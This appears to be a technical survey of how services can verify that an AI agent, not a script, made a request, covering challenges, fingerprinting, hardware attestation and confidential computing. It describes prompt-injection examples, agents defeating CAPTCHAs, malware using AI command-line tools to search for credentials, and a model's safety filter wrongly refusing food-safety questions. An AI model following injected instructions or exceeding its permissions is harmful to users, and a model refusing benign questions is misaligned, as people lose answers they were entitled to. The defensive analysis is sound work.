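A key doesn't show whether a language model chose the action. Xu and Li (2026) address that question in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They want services to be able to admit agents while keeping out simple scripts, which can send junk at almost no cost. They define a model as participating in an interaction if its output helps to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. To get evidence of participation, they tested both a challenge that the caller has to answer and an analysis of how the caller behaves.

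The challenge is a reading-comprehension question that the service can generate and mark without a language model of its own. In advance, Xu and Li used a model to write a private library of 40 report templates, 291 questions and 208 names for the things in the reports. Each question comes with a small function that computes its answer. At run time, the service picks facts at random, inserts them into a template and applies the function to the same facts:

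`correct answer = f(facts)`

The caller receives only the finished report and the question, so it has to find the facts in the prose. In one example, the caller must read a 624-word laboratory report and say which of two receptors had the higher IC50, a measure of concentration. The report gives 0.14 for one and 8.35 for the other, among dozens of irrelevant figures. The service already has both numbers, so it doesn't need to read the report.

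Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts. The models scored between 85% and 100%, and together they answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%. A script that looked for keywords near possible answers scored 21%, and one that extracted facts with fixed patterns scored 4%. The models used an average of about 1,647 tokens (word fragments) per challenge, mostly to read the report. Their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, while the service's own work took about a third of a millisecond. Two of the failures occurred because Claude Haiku 5.5's safety filters blocked questions about food safety, so an honest agent can fail for reasons unrelated to how well it reads.

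A score of 21% is too high for a script if the service allows retries, because the script would pass after about five attempts on average. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce the script's chance of passing to about 0.9%, if its successes are independent. It would also reduce the weakest model's chance to 61% and triple the number of questions every agent has to answer. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple scripts can answer, which seems the better remedy.

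The scripts were also a weak test, because neither was written for these templates. Xu and Li acknowledge that someone who knows the template library could solve the challenges with fixed rules. An attacker could reconstruct the library by collecting enough challenges, so the service would have to keep replacing templates. The result shows that these questions are easy for models but not for two generic scripts. It doesn't show how well a script would do after a motivated attacker had worked on it for a month.

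Even a perfect challenge would prove only that the caller could get an answer from a model. A script could forward the question to any commercial model, return the answer and then continue without one. If one pass allowed 1,000 further requests, the script would use an average of fewer than two tokens per request. Xu and Li recognize that frequent challenges burden honest agents, while broad permissions after a single pass let scripts through. They also argue that an attacker who uses a model has met the participation requirement and paid for it. That's reasonable if the aim is to make spam more expensive, but it doesn't help maintainers who want changes only from an assistant they know.

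### Recognizing an agent by its behaviour

For their passive test, Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to an experimental shopping website. Twelve people each completed three tasks twice, such as finding a USB drive under a price limit. The other visits came from six bot configurations that followed fixed rules and three agents that used a language model to choose their actions. Three of the bots were designed to deceive. One imitated a human with real mouse and keyboard input, and the other two used software made for agents.

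Some obvious clues turned out to be poor ones. Agents waited a median of 3.2 seconds between requests, against 0.4 seconds for bots, but a script can simply wait longer. Bots and agents that used the same browser software had identical network fingerprints. Xu and Li therefore extracted 40 features from each visit, including window size, clicks, scrolling, pointer movement and the order and timing of actions. They left out the one bot that never loaded pages in a browser. Four standard classifiers then had to sort visits into humans, bots and agents:

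| Classifier | Correct, out of 600 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 600 | None |
| XGBoost | 593 | 7 agents taken for bots |
| Support vector machine | 554 | 46 bots taken for agents |
| Logistic regression | 553 | 47 bots taken for agents |

The average accuracy was 95.8%. All four classifiers recognized every human visit, so their only errors were in telling bots from agents, the distinction Proof-of-Agentness depends on. Two of the classifiers each mislabeled about 13% of bot visits as agents.

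The test was easier than the average suggests. Each classifier trained on two of the tasks and was tested on the third, with different people in the training and test sets but the same bots and agents in both. The test therefore didn't measure whether the classifiers could recognize an agent they had never encountered. All three agents also used models from one OpenAI family. Xu and Li call for a larger study, and a useful one would use some programs only for testing.

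Xu and Li also propose combining the evidence in an AgentScore from 0 to 100. A caller scores 100 if it passes a challenge or has a verified declaration, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. Otherwise, the score is the classifier's estimated probability that the caller is an agent, multiplied by 100. This score mixes evidence of the caller's identity with evidence that it is an agent, which a service should keep separate. Xu and Li themselves observe that a script can use an authenticated agent's identity, yet the signature alone would give that script a score of 100.

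### Recognizing a product by its fingerprint

A service can also use fingerprinting to try to identify the specific product. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built websites to record visitors, then sent 12 tools to those sites in January and February 2026. Six were web agents, including OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent. Three were simple download programs, and three were browser automation frameworks, which let a script control a real browser. The researchers also visited the sites by hand for comparison. After discarding failed visits, they had 1,383.

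Fayolle and colleagues collected information from three layers of each connection. The IP layer shows which network the visitor came from. The TLS layer covers the opening message of an encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The pattern of this list varies between programs. The browser layer consists of details such as screen size, permissions and number of processor cores, and a script on the page collects most of them. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the tool from each layer separately and from combinations of layers. They left out the simple download programs, which don't run scripts on a page.

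| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IP | 59.6% |
| TLS | 45.4% |
| IP and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Agents in the cloud were easier to identify because they ran in uniform environments. Every ChatGPT Agent visit had a screen size of 1280 by 960, which no other tool shared, and its browser reported 13 processor cores. It also openly sent the headers that Web Bot Auth uses. Agents on the researchers' own computers used the local network and often the local browser, and their IP and TLS information overlapped with that of human visitors. Trying to hide an agent could make it easier to identify. For example, Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a permission setting of "default", which isn't a standard value.

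A service may recognize a tool without being able to stop it. OpenClaw, and Claude for Chrome when running on Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence in the study, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to admit only humans. Cloudflare's free bot protection let even the simple download programs through, apparently because they connected from a university network with a good reputation.

The 99.3% figure was measured under narrow conditions. All the local tools and human visits came from two Linux computers with the same type of processor, and the same computers supplied both training and test data. Fayolle and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other browsers, operating systems or hardware. Several tools changed noticeably during the four-month study, so a service would have to keep collecting new fingerprints. The classifier also chose from a fixed list of tools, so it would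 assign a product outside the list to the nearest match unless the service added an "unknown" option.

*FP-Agent* (2026) combines browser fingerprints with how seven browsing agents interact with a website, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines network and timing data with behaviour in the browser to attribute visits to specific agents. Combining signals makes imitation harder, but the service still infers the product from what the client sends. A modified copy of an agent that uses the same browser in the same way could leave much the same fingerprint as the original.

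The service can learn less about the client in the pull request example, because a coding assistant typically calls the code-hosting service's programming interface directly, without opening a web page. The service has no scrolls or pointer movements to analyse, and it can't run a script to collect details of the screen. It has the IP address, the TLS pattern and the headers, but a script that uses the same network library on the same laptop could match all three. The headers are no better as evidence than the environment variables that some coding assistants set to identify themselves to other programs on the computer, since a script can set either.

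### Which claims the methods support

| Method | The caller holds a known key | A model took part | This is the named product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from the operator's servers | Yes | No | Only on the operator's word |
| Signature with a key in every laptop copy | Yes, but so may any script | No | No |
| Reading challenge | No | Yes for that answer, if scripts can't pass | No |
| Analysis of behaviour | No | Probable, for familiar kinds of agent | Possible, for familiar products |
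| Network and browser fingerprint | No | Only by inference from the product | Probable for familiar products in a browser, weak for direct calls |

A signature from the operator's servers comes closest to what the maintainers want. If the operator uses one key only for the hosted assistant, the service has the operator's word that a request signed with that key came from the assistant. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to distinguish, which would make this possible. The signature doesn't cover the build, the model or the instructions, so the service still has to trust the operator about those.

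Combining methods helps with the hosted assistant but much less with the laptop. The operator's server could sign the answer to a reading challenge, which would show that the key's holder got the answer from a model. On the laptop, a script could take the developer's access token, copy the assistant's headers, use a commercial model to answer the challenge and then open the pull request itself. The service needs evidence from a part of the laptop that the script can't control to exclude that script.

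## Attesting agents that run on a user's own computer

A script can copy everything the assistant sends over the network, but it can't copy a private key out of a well-made security chip. Apple's App Attest relies on this: it gives an app a key that stays in the device's hardware, and Apple certifies which app the key belongs to. iPhones have had App Attest since iOS 14, and Macs gained it in 2026 with macOS 27. It is the closest thing to a ready-made solution for agents that run on laptops, although Apple designed it for apps that talk to their own developer's server.

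### How App Attest works

Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a talk for developers, explains how a server can reject requests from modified copies of an app. Suppose the coding assistant is a Mac app and the code-hosting service is the server. The exchange would work like this:

1. The assistant asks App Attest for a key. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor in Apple devices, generates a key pair and keeps the private half. The assistant receives only an identifier, which is a hash of the public half.
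2. The code-hosting service sends a one-time challenge. The assistant passes a hash of it to App Attest.
3. App Attest sends an Apple server some data about the laptop's hardware, which the Secure Enclave recorded at start-up. The server checks the data and returns an attestation, which contains a certificate for the key, a description of the app and a receipt.
4. The service checks that the certificate leads back to Apple's published root certificate, that it matches the challenge, and that the app is the one it expects. It then stores the public key.
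5. With each later request, the assistant sends an assertion, which is a signature by the same key over the request and a counter.

According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the description of the app contains a hash of the app's identity, which on a Mac combines the developer's team identifier with the identifier in the app's code signature. It also gives the app's version and how the developer distributed it, for example through the App Store or directly with a Developer ID certificate. The service could therefore accept one developer's assistant above a minimum version. The description would reveal nothing about the language model, the system prompt or the user's additions.

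The assertion ties the key to a particular request. App Attest signs this value:

`SHA256(authenticator data || SHA256(request))`

The authenticator data includes the app's identity and the counter. If the request contains the proposed code, the signature protects that too. The counter starts at zero and must increase with every assertion, so a service that stores the last value can detect a replay.

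Assertions are quick because the device makes them without contacting Apple. One developer on Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck* forum measured about 80 milliseconds for an assertion on an iPhone, but seven to eight seconds for an attestation in production. If the times are similar on a Mac, a coding assistant could sign every pull request, provided it got its attestation in the background beforehand.

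### Counting keys to find a shared device

The key can't leave the laptop, but a genuine app can still use it on someone else's behalf. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a developer called Lou asked Apple how that could happen. An Apple engineer described a device set up only to generate attestations from a genuine copy of the app and pass them to modified copies on other devices.

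Apple's countermeasure is a fraud metric, which its *Assessing fraud risk* defines as the approximate number of keys that one device has attested for the app in the past 30 days. The server sends Apple the receipt from an attestation and gets back a new receipt containing the number. The number should normally be low, but it rises if someone reinstalls the app, restores the device from a backup or gives the device to another person, because App Attest keys don't survive these events. Apple advises developers to investigate sudden increases but not to block users because of the number alone.

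The metric counts keys, so it would miss a device that used a single key to sign for a hundred callers. Apple covers this case by telling servers to check that no other user has the same key. A shared device then needs a new key for each account, which the metric can count.

The code-hosting service could verify the assistant's attestations by itself, but it would have to ask the assistant's developer for the fraud metric. A request for the metric needs an authentication token from the developer's own Apple account, and Apple rejects a token that doesn't match the receipt.

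A service can use App Attest to verify other companies' apps. Anthropic, for example, lets developers register their apps with its Claude platform by entering an Apple team identifier and up to 32 app identifiers. Anthropic warns in its documentation that App Attest identifies the app, not the person using it. A code-hosting service could keep a similar register of coding assistants.

### What changes on a Mac

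A Mac's owner can alter much more of the system than an iPhone's owner can, so Apple sets an extra condition for App Attest keys on Macs. The Mac must be in Full Security mode, which verifies the integrity of the operating system. It must also have System Integrity Protection (SIP) on, a feature that keeps unauthorized code out of protected parts of the system. Both are on by default. The certificate contains a code for this condition, and Apple tells servers to trust a Mac's key only if the code has one exact value.

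Apple gives the example of an attacker who turns off SIP, modifies an app, re-signs it and tampers with the App Attest software. The server can still detect the attack because the attestation shows that SIP is off. It's less clear what happens if the owner turns SIP off after a successful attestation. A developer asked in Apple's forum whether the Secure Enclave enforces the SIP setting and binds it to the key, or whether ordinary software reads the setting at the time. The post had no replies. Until Apple answers, a cautious service would request a new attestation from time to time.

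Early users reported other problems in the same forum. A development build of an app on macOS 27.0.1 returned evidence marked as production, and the server rejected it. Another developer found four places where the values in Apple's published sample attestation contradicted the accompanying instructions. A company with about 360,000 active iPhone users found that attestation failed repeatedly for about 30 of them, in some cases for weeks and even after they reinstalled the app. The company was reluctant to let them in without attestation, because an attacker could then pretend to have the same problem.

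### Which programs can use it

Many coding assistants are command-line tools that people start from a terminal, so it matters whether App Attest works for programs that aren't ordinary Mac apps. Apple's reference page, *isSupported*, is out of date on this point and still lists the service as unavailable on every Mac. The clearest answers come from Apple engineers in three forum threads: *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*, *AppAttest for MacOS27* and *macOS support?*.

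| Program on macOS 27 | Can it use App Attest? |
|---|---|
| Full Mac app that runs in a user's session | Yes |
| iPad app that runs on a Mac | Yes |
| Extension inside a Mac app | No |
| Background service (daemon) or system extension | No |
| Command-line tool | Apparently not, since Apple excludes "other non-app processes" |

The last row is an inference, because none of the engineers mentioned command-line tools by name. The rule could change, since they invited developers to request support for more kinds of program. For now it excludes a good deal of agent software, such as Entrabot, which runs on Macs as a signed background process, according to Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*.

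A developer could get around the rule by shipping a small Mac app alongside the command-line tool. The app could hold the App Attest key and sign requests for the tool, or it could vouch for a key that belongs to the tool. A-SIT Plus describes the basic technique for vouching for a key. The app includes another public key in the data it submits for attestation, and the server extracts that key after checking Apple's signature, which confirms that the genuine app submitted it.

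In both arrangements, the app has to check whether the program requesting its help is really the coding assistant. It can't use Apple's certificate for this, because the certificate covers only the app.

### The nearest equivalents on Android and Windows

Android has two attestation mechanisms, though neither helps with a coding assistant on an ordinary laptop. With key attestation, an app obtains a certificate for a key in protected hardware. The certificate records how the hardware protects the key, whether the phone started a verified operating system, and the app's package name and signing certificate. The operating system supplies the details about the app, so a compromised system could supply false ones. Google's Play Integrity is closer to App Attest. Google's servers determine whether the app matches a version distributed through Google Play and whether the device passes Google's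 checks. An app that never went through Google Play can't pass all of these checks.

Windows has most of the components for attestation, but no comparable service that combines them for use by any app with any server. The TPM supplies attested keys and start-up measurements, and Authenticode, Windows' code-signing system, identifies a program's publisher. However, *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature. On Windows, as with command-line tools on a Mac, another program has to identify the assistant.

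### A local trust anchor

In *Delegated authority, running locally*, Horia Culea (2026) of 1Password, which makes a password manager, proposes a local trust anchor. This is a separate signed application that the user already trusts with secrets. It keeps a private key in the Secure Enclave or the TPM and registers the matching public key with an authorization server when the user installs the application.

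Before the coding assistant opens a pull request, it requests a credential from the anchor. The anchor has the operating system check the assistant's code signature and publisher. If both are correct, the anchor signs a credential that lasts ten minutes or less and names the publisher, the type of agent and the running copy. The assistant can't choose the publisher's name, because the anchor takes it from the signature.

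The developer then logs in with a passkey or a similar method. The authorization server combines that login with the assistant's credential and issues an access token that names both the developer and the assistant. In Culea's version of the pull request example, the token lets the assistant open a pull request in one repository and do nothing else. For each tool call, the assistant also needs a token that lasts about 60 seconds and is tied to a declared purpose.

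The code-hosting service has to trust the authorization server, which trusts the anchor, which trusts the operating system. Nobody attests the assistant directly. Culea says the design narrows the gap but can't close it without a hardware root for the agent itself, and calls the whole architecture "aspirational". But parts of it are in use. According to Culea, 1Password for Claude checks the connecting program's code signature, asks the person to approve each request and records what it grants. It doesn't yet issue the agent credentials or the 60-second tokens.

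Culea argues that the short tokens would also stop a prompt injection. If hidden text led the assistant to try to delete a branch, the service would refuse, because the assistant's token covers only the pull request. But the assistant itself declares the purpose and requests each token, so a manipulated assistant could declare a new purpose and request another token. The limit on the access token is what protects the branch. An injection that stays within that limit, such as one that produces a pull request with a hidden flaw, could still succeed. Culea concedes that checking a declared purpose doesn't establish what the user really wanted.

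### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan starts from passkeys, the login keys that replace passwords for people. A passkey works only for the website it belongs to, and the browser determines which website that is. The Agent Authenticator would do the same for agents. It is a background service, separate from the agent and with its own privileges, that keeps a different hardware key for each service the agent contacts.

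Before the assistant can use its key for the code-hosting service, the developer signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services, actions and resources, sets an expiry date, and names the actions that need fresh approval. The mandate alone could then authorize routine pull requests, while publishing a package would prompt the developer to approve that one action, on a phone if necessary.

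The harness supplies the service's address from the live network connection, and the language model can't change it. If a prompt injection sends the assistant to an attacker's website, the authenticator has no key for that address. This works only if the harness is genuine, so the problem of identifying the software remains.

Services wouldn't have to interpret every manufacturer's evidence. The authenticator converts it into one of four assurance levels:

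| Level | What protects the key | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key in a file |
| AL1 | The platform's key store without isolated hardware, or a cloud identity alone | A key that the operating system holds |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with the rest of the machine's software not isolated | TPM 2.0, Secure Enclave through App Attest, Android's StrongBox chip |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates and measures the agent's code | Confidential computing in the cloud |

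A laptop would typically reach AL2. At that level, the code-hosting service can rely on the key being safe from copying by a thief, but not on the program using the key being the coding assistant. The scale's first three levels rank only how well the key is protected, and few laptops could reach AL3, the first level that takes the agent's code into account.

The design also conflicts with Apple's current rules. Ganesan wants the authenticator to run on a Mac as a system daemon, outside the agent's user account or sandbox, and lists App Attest as a way to reach AL2. Apple's engineers say daemons can't use App Attest. The authenticator could run as an ordinary app instead, but with less separation from the agent.

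Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. Using published accounts of five real incidents, Ganesan, who designed the system, estimates that it would have contained two and blocked three.

### Steele's credential helper

In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Aidan Steele (2026) presents a working demonstration with a narrower purpose. It is meant to let companies that use Amazon's cloud tell from their logs whether an engineer or an agent on the engineer's laptop caused an action. When a command-line tool on the laptop needs cloud credentials, it runs a small program called a credential helper. Steele uses App Attest to show that a request for credentials came from an unmodified copy of the helper.

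The helper identifies the agent from environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code, for instance, sets a variable with its session number, and other coding agents do something similar. The helper reports what it finds to a login server, and the agent's name then appears in Amazon's log. Steele's sample entry contains the agent's name, its session, the laptop's serial number and a field that gives the source of the identification as "env".

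That field is a useful precaution because Apple's hardware supports the claim that the genuine helper made the report, but nothing comparable supports the report's description of the agent. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and says that a malicious agent could hide by starting tools without the usual variables.

The consequences depend on what the service is checking for. A company that gives agents less access than people would mistake a hidden agent for a person and give it too much access. The maintainers in the laptop example want to admit a particular assistant, but a script could pass as that assistant by setting its variable. Steele presents the tool as an aid to operations, not a security barrier. An AI system wrote the code, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely.

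### Why an attested app is not yet an attested agent

All three designs identify a program on the laptop, and the service must then infer something about an agent from that program's identity. The inference can be wrong even if every signature is valid.

A signature on a general interpreter, like a hash of one, doesn't identify the script it runs. Culea's anchor would reject an interpreter from the wrong publisher, but it would accept the right interpreter running the wrong script unless it also checked the script files. The assistant's developer can reduce the problem by packaging the interpreter and scripts as one signed app, but the signature wouldn't cover what the app loads later, including plug-ins and settings.

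The Agent Authenticator also checks the caller's ancestry. It signs only for processes that it started and their descendants, so an unrelated script under the same interpreter would get no signature. However, coding assistants often start other programs. If the assistant installs a software package with a malicious installation script, that script is a descendant of the assistant and could pass the ancestry check. A code signature could distinguish the script from the assistant on systems that provide one, and the mandate would limit the damage. Steele's design stops somebody from substituting a modified helper, but it doesn't examine the agent's program.

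A genuine assistant can also act on someone else's instructions, from a script or from malware the user hasn't noticed. In a 2025 attack on the software package Nx, malicious versions stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to the account Ganesan cites. The malware searched for the secrets using AI command-line tools already on the machines. It didn't need to modify these tools, so checking their code signatures would have found nothing wrong.

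Culea and Ganesan respond with human approval and narrow permissions. These measures would stop malware from publishing a package if the developer read the approval request and refused it. They would do less to stop a routine pull request that the mandate already allows. Ganesan acknowledges that frequent requests may tire people into approving everything, and that nobody has yet tested how carefully people would read the requests. Steele's helper would record the agent's session in the log, where an investigator could later look it up, but the helper wouldn't prevent the action.

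Other programs under the same user account are also a risk, because they may be able to read what the assistant has in memory or on disk. For example, according to *Skipping the lock*, by the security company Silverfort, a weakness in Claude Code's command-line tool let any process on a Mac read its stored credentials. Keeping the private key in hardware prevents the worst outcome, in which a thief takes the key away and uses it indefinitely.

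Tokens are harder to protect. In Culea's design, the assistant holds no lasting key, but a stolen access token would work for about 15 minutes, and Culea accepts the risk that another process could steal one in that time. Ganesan binds each access token to the agent's hardware key, so a stolen token is useless without a fresh signature from the authenticator. A hostile process that took control of the assistant from inside could still request that signature. Steele's helper encrypts the credentials it stores on disk, but it has to give usable ones to the tool that requested them, and App Attest doesn't protect them after that.

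The user of a personal laptop is usually also its administrator. With SIP on, App Attest prevents even an administrator from making the simpler changes to the system undetected. Less obvious compromises may go unnoticed, and Apple says that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system. Culea's anchor relies on the operating system to check signatures, so a compromised system could make it accept false results. Ganesan's threat model excludes hostile administrators. If an administrator stopped the authenticator, its signed log would show a gap, but somebody would have to look for it.

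An employer can help by managing the laptop. Jamf's *WWDC26* reports that administrators of managed Macs can now specify which programs may run, including command-line tools. Such a list could block many of the scripts that might drive the assistant, but the code-hosting service would still need evidence that the list was in force. Culea's authorization server meets a small part of this need by recording whether the laptop is managed, and it applies stricter rules if it isn't.

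Human approval also works only if the developer and the service want the same thing, as they do when malware attacks an honest developer. But the maintainers' rule also applies to a developer who would rather use a script and will approve everything it does. Passkeys and approval prompts don't stop that developer, so the service has to rely on whatever the developer can't change. On a Mac, that is mainly the Secure Enclave, the protected parts of the operating system and the signed app.

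### Proving that a laptop is genuine without naming it

Hardware keys that let a service recognize misbehaving callers also let it recognize all other callers. If the coding assistant used one key everywhere, attestation would give the laptop a tracking number that the user couldn't easily change. A code-hosting service, a package registry and a cloud company could then compare records and find that three accounts belonged to the same laptop.

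Apple limits this by giving each app its own keys and discarding them when someone reinstalls the app. The fraud metric is a count that doesn't identify the device to the developer's server. Apple's server does receive data about the device, so the user must trust Apple with it. The protection also works less well for an agent than for an ordinary app. A coding assistant that contacted twelve services could create a separate key for each, but its fraud metric would then be at least 12, and an honest user's laptop might look like one that was serving other people's modified copies.

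Ganesan uses a separate key for each service but notes that the hardware's attestation can still link those keys. Sending services only the assurance level would hide some identifying detail. Ganesan leaves a fuller solution to future work and mentions Direct Anonymous Attestation as one candidate.

Direct Anonymous Attestation lets a device prove that it belongs to a group, such as all genuine chips from one manufacturer, without revealing which member it is. Cryptographers published the first version in 2004, and the TPM 2.0 standard supports a later one. It has two stages:

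1. To join the group, the chip chooses a secret number. The issuer, for example the manufacturer, checks that the chip is genuine and signs the secret without seeing it.
2. To attest, the chip signs a message together with a zero-knowledge proof, a way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the chip knows a secret with a valid signature from the issuer. It discloses neither the secret nor the signature.

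The verifier learns that some member of the group signed the message. If it receives two such messages, it can't tell whether they came from the same laptop. That is good for privacy but awkward for a service that wants to limit each laptop to ten pull requests an hour. The protocol therefore has an option that lets one service recognize a returning device while different services can't compare notes. The chip computes a pseudonym from its secret and a base number that it derives from the service's name:

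`pseudonym = base^secret mod p`

Here p is a very large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by it. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the chip used its certified secret. With p = 23, which is far too small for real use, two laptops would have these pseudonyms:

| | Code-hosting service (base 4) | Package registry (base 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop A, secret 7 | 8 | 2 |
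| Laptop B, secret 5 | 12 | 13 |

The code-hosting service receives 8 every time laptop A returns, so it can count the laptop's requests. The registry receives 2 instead. With numbers of realistic size, no known method can efficiently determine that 8 and 2 come from the same secret.

Revocation is difficult for the same reason. If somebody extracts laptop A's secret and publishes it, each service can raise its own base to the power of 7 and block the result. But an attacker who extracts a secret will probably not publish it. In that case, the code-hosting service can block 8 after seeing abuse, but it can't tell the registry to block 2 because it doesn't know that number.

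Intel's version, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), adds a way to revoke a device without knowing its secret. The code-hosting service reports the pair (4, 8) to a shared list. From then on, every laptop that attests to any service has to prove that its secret doesn't turn 4 into 8. Laptop B can prove this because its secret turns 4 into 12, but laptop A can't. Each new entry on the list adds work for honest users, because every laptop has to make another proof and every service has to check it. Somebody also has to decide which complaints justify an entry. A mistaken entry would shut an innocent person's laptop out of every service that uses the list, and the list's operator wouldn't know whom to notify.

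By 2016, Intel said it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys, which shows that group signatures can work on a large scale. None of the three designs for agents uses EPID or Direct Anonymous Attestation yet, and proving that a chip belongs to a group would not identify the assistant. It would also hide little from the code-hosting service in the pull request example, because the developer's access token already identifies the account. The main benefit would be to prevent that service and the others from linking the developer's separate accounts through the laptop.

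## Attesting agents that run in the cloud

A coding assistant on a laptop works among the developer's files, compilers and shell, which makes it hard to isolate. A hosted copy can run in its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer that may share a physical server with others. It copies the project there, makes its changes, and sends a pull request when it finishes. Some server processors can isolate the whole virtual machine and attest to the software it started, so the harness, its interpreter and its compilers can all run inside the trusted execution environment.

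On an ordinary server, the cloud company runs virtual machines using software called a hypervisor, which can read and change their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and keeps the hypervisor out. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) counts these two and a design from Arm as the most mature hardware attestation that agents can currently use.

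### From the launch image to the agent

The processor measures only what is loaded before a confidential virtual machine starts. The hypervisor loads an initial image, typically firmware, into memory, and the processor hashes that image before running it. Software inside the machine can later request a signed report containing this launch hash, the version of the processor's security firmware, whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the requesting software chooses. The launch hash usually doesn't cover the coding assistant, because the operating system and the assistant load from a disk afterwards.

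Other registers have to record what loads later. Intel's TDX has four of these registers, which software can extend in the same way as a TPM's. AMD's SEV-SNP has none, so designs for AMD servers can add a virtual TPM, a software version of that security chip.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of this kind for AMD servers. The processor measures a small monitor that contains the virtual TPM. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the operating system and the software that manages the agents. Each step extends the virtual TPM with a measurement, and start-up continues only if that measurement matches a reference value stored in the monitor. When someone first uses an agent, the managing software hashes the agent's code, its policy, the model's weights and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that tune a model for a task).

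Applied to the hosted coding assistant, such a chain could look like this:

| Part | What takes the measurement | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, monitor and virtual TPM | The processor, at launch | A hash of the launch image |
| Operating system | The firmware, before starting it | The builder's published hash |
| Harness, including scripts | The managing software, before starting it | The developer's published hash |
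| Model weights | The managing software, before loading them | A hash from the model's maker |
| System prompt | The managing software, as a file or part of the harness | The developer's published hash |
| Installed tools | The managing software, one at a time | A list of approved tools |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | The GPU itself, in a separate signed report | The GPU maker's reference values |

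The GPU needs its own report because it runs the model outside the memory that the main processor encrypts. A confidential GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, can attest to its identity, its firmware version and its ability to protect data from the rest of the server. It then sets up an encrypted channel with the virtual machine. The GPU's report covers only its hardware and firmware, so the virtual machine that loads the weights still has to supply their hash.

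Two valid reports could come from two different servers. Bodea and colleagues link them by including a hash of the GPU's report in the data that the main processor signs, along with the verifier's nonce and a hash of a public key. The processor accepts only 64 bytes, and one way to fit all three values is to hash them together:

`report data = H(nonce || H(GPU report) || H(public key))`

If an attacker substitutes another GPU's report, the value no longer matches.

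### Releasing keys only after a match

The public key in that formula turns attestation from a status report into a lock. Suppose a company wants to give the hosted assistant a secret, such as the decryption key for proprietary model weights. The exchange could work like this:

1. The virtual machine generates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report data.
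2. The company checks both signed reports and compares the measurements with its reference values.
3. If everything matches, the company encrypts the secret so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the secret and continues. A machine with a modified harness would have produced a different measurement, and the company would have sent nothing.

In Bodea and colleagues' version, the user checks the reports, then agrees on a shared key with the virtual machine and encrypts every request with it. A company with many agents would more likely run a key broker, a service that makes the comparison automatically.

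A key broker could also help a code-hosting service that can't process attestation. The service may already accept requests signed with the assistant operator's key. The broker could give that key only to virtual machines with approved measurements, much as Novak and colleagues propose for workloads in general. An ordinary signature would then be evidence that a request came from approved software, as well as from the operator.

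However, the code-hosting service receives only the signature, not the broker's rules. If the assistant's operator runs the broker, the service must again trust the operator, who could give the key to any program. To avoid this, the service needs either a broker run by someone else or the reports themselves. The measured harness must also keep the key from leaving the virtual machine.

### Omega and its three requirements

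Bodea and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, built their chain into a system called Omega. They set three requirements for trusting an agent in the cloud and illustrate them with an agent that analyses confidential employee data for a company's compliance department.

First, the cloud operator must not be able to read or alter any of the agent's sensitive computation, including the employee data in main memory, the model's work on the GPU, stored notes and messages to other agents. Second, the company must be able to verify everything from outside parties that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the model, the adapter, the tools and a second agent that retrieves documents. Third, every tool call and network request must be subject to enforceable rules and appear in a log that reveals tampering.

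Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine, although the obvious design would give each agent its own. AMD's processors enforce privilege levels inside the machine. The monitor has the highest level, the managing software the next, and the agents and the model the lowest. An agent has no network access of its own. It has to send each tool call to the managing software, which checks the call against a written policy before passing it on.

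In one example, a user asks for a guitar, and hidden text tells the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A policy that allows only one purchase would block the second. A hash of the policy becomes part of the evidence, so a verifier can tell which rules were in force, but not whether they were good rules. If the policy's author had misspelled the purchase function's name in the rule that limits purchases, the hash would still match and the agent might buy the second guitar.

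Omega avoids repeating the whole chain for each request. It measures the platform at start-up and the agent's code and model on first use, and stores the results in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, and combines these with the stored values in a new report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. The report connects one output to a known model and agent, which a launch measurement alone can't do.

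### What Omega costs

Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype on a server with two AMD processors and one Nvidia H100. They compared it with containers (a lighter form of isolation that doesn't protect against the operator), ordinary virtual machines, and a setup that gave each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

| Cost | One confidential machine per agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | About 500 per server, a limit of SEV-SNP | Omega avoids the limit by sharing one machine |
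| Peak memory | 10.55 times as much as Omega | Omega used 1.54 GiB more than containers |
| Time to start an agent | About 18.1 seconds | Omega took about 0.1 seconds |
| Random reads from storage | 273,000 per second | Ordinary virtual machine 380,000; no virtual machine 629,000 |
| Random writes to storage | 207,000 per second | Ordinary virtual machine 247,000; no virtual machine 285,000 |

The memory figures come from idle agents, each running an empty loop. The gap would be smaller for busy assistants with large projects. The storage figures explain why Omega has its own storage engine, which bypasses the operating system and encrypts data before it leaves the virtual machine.

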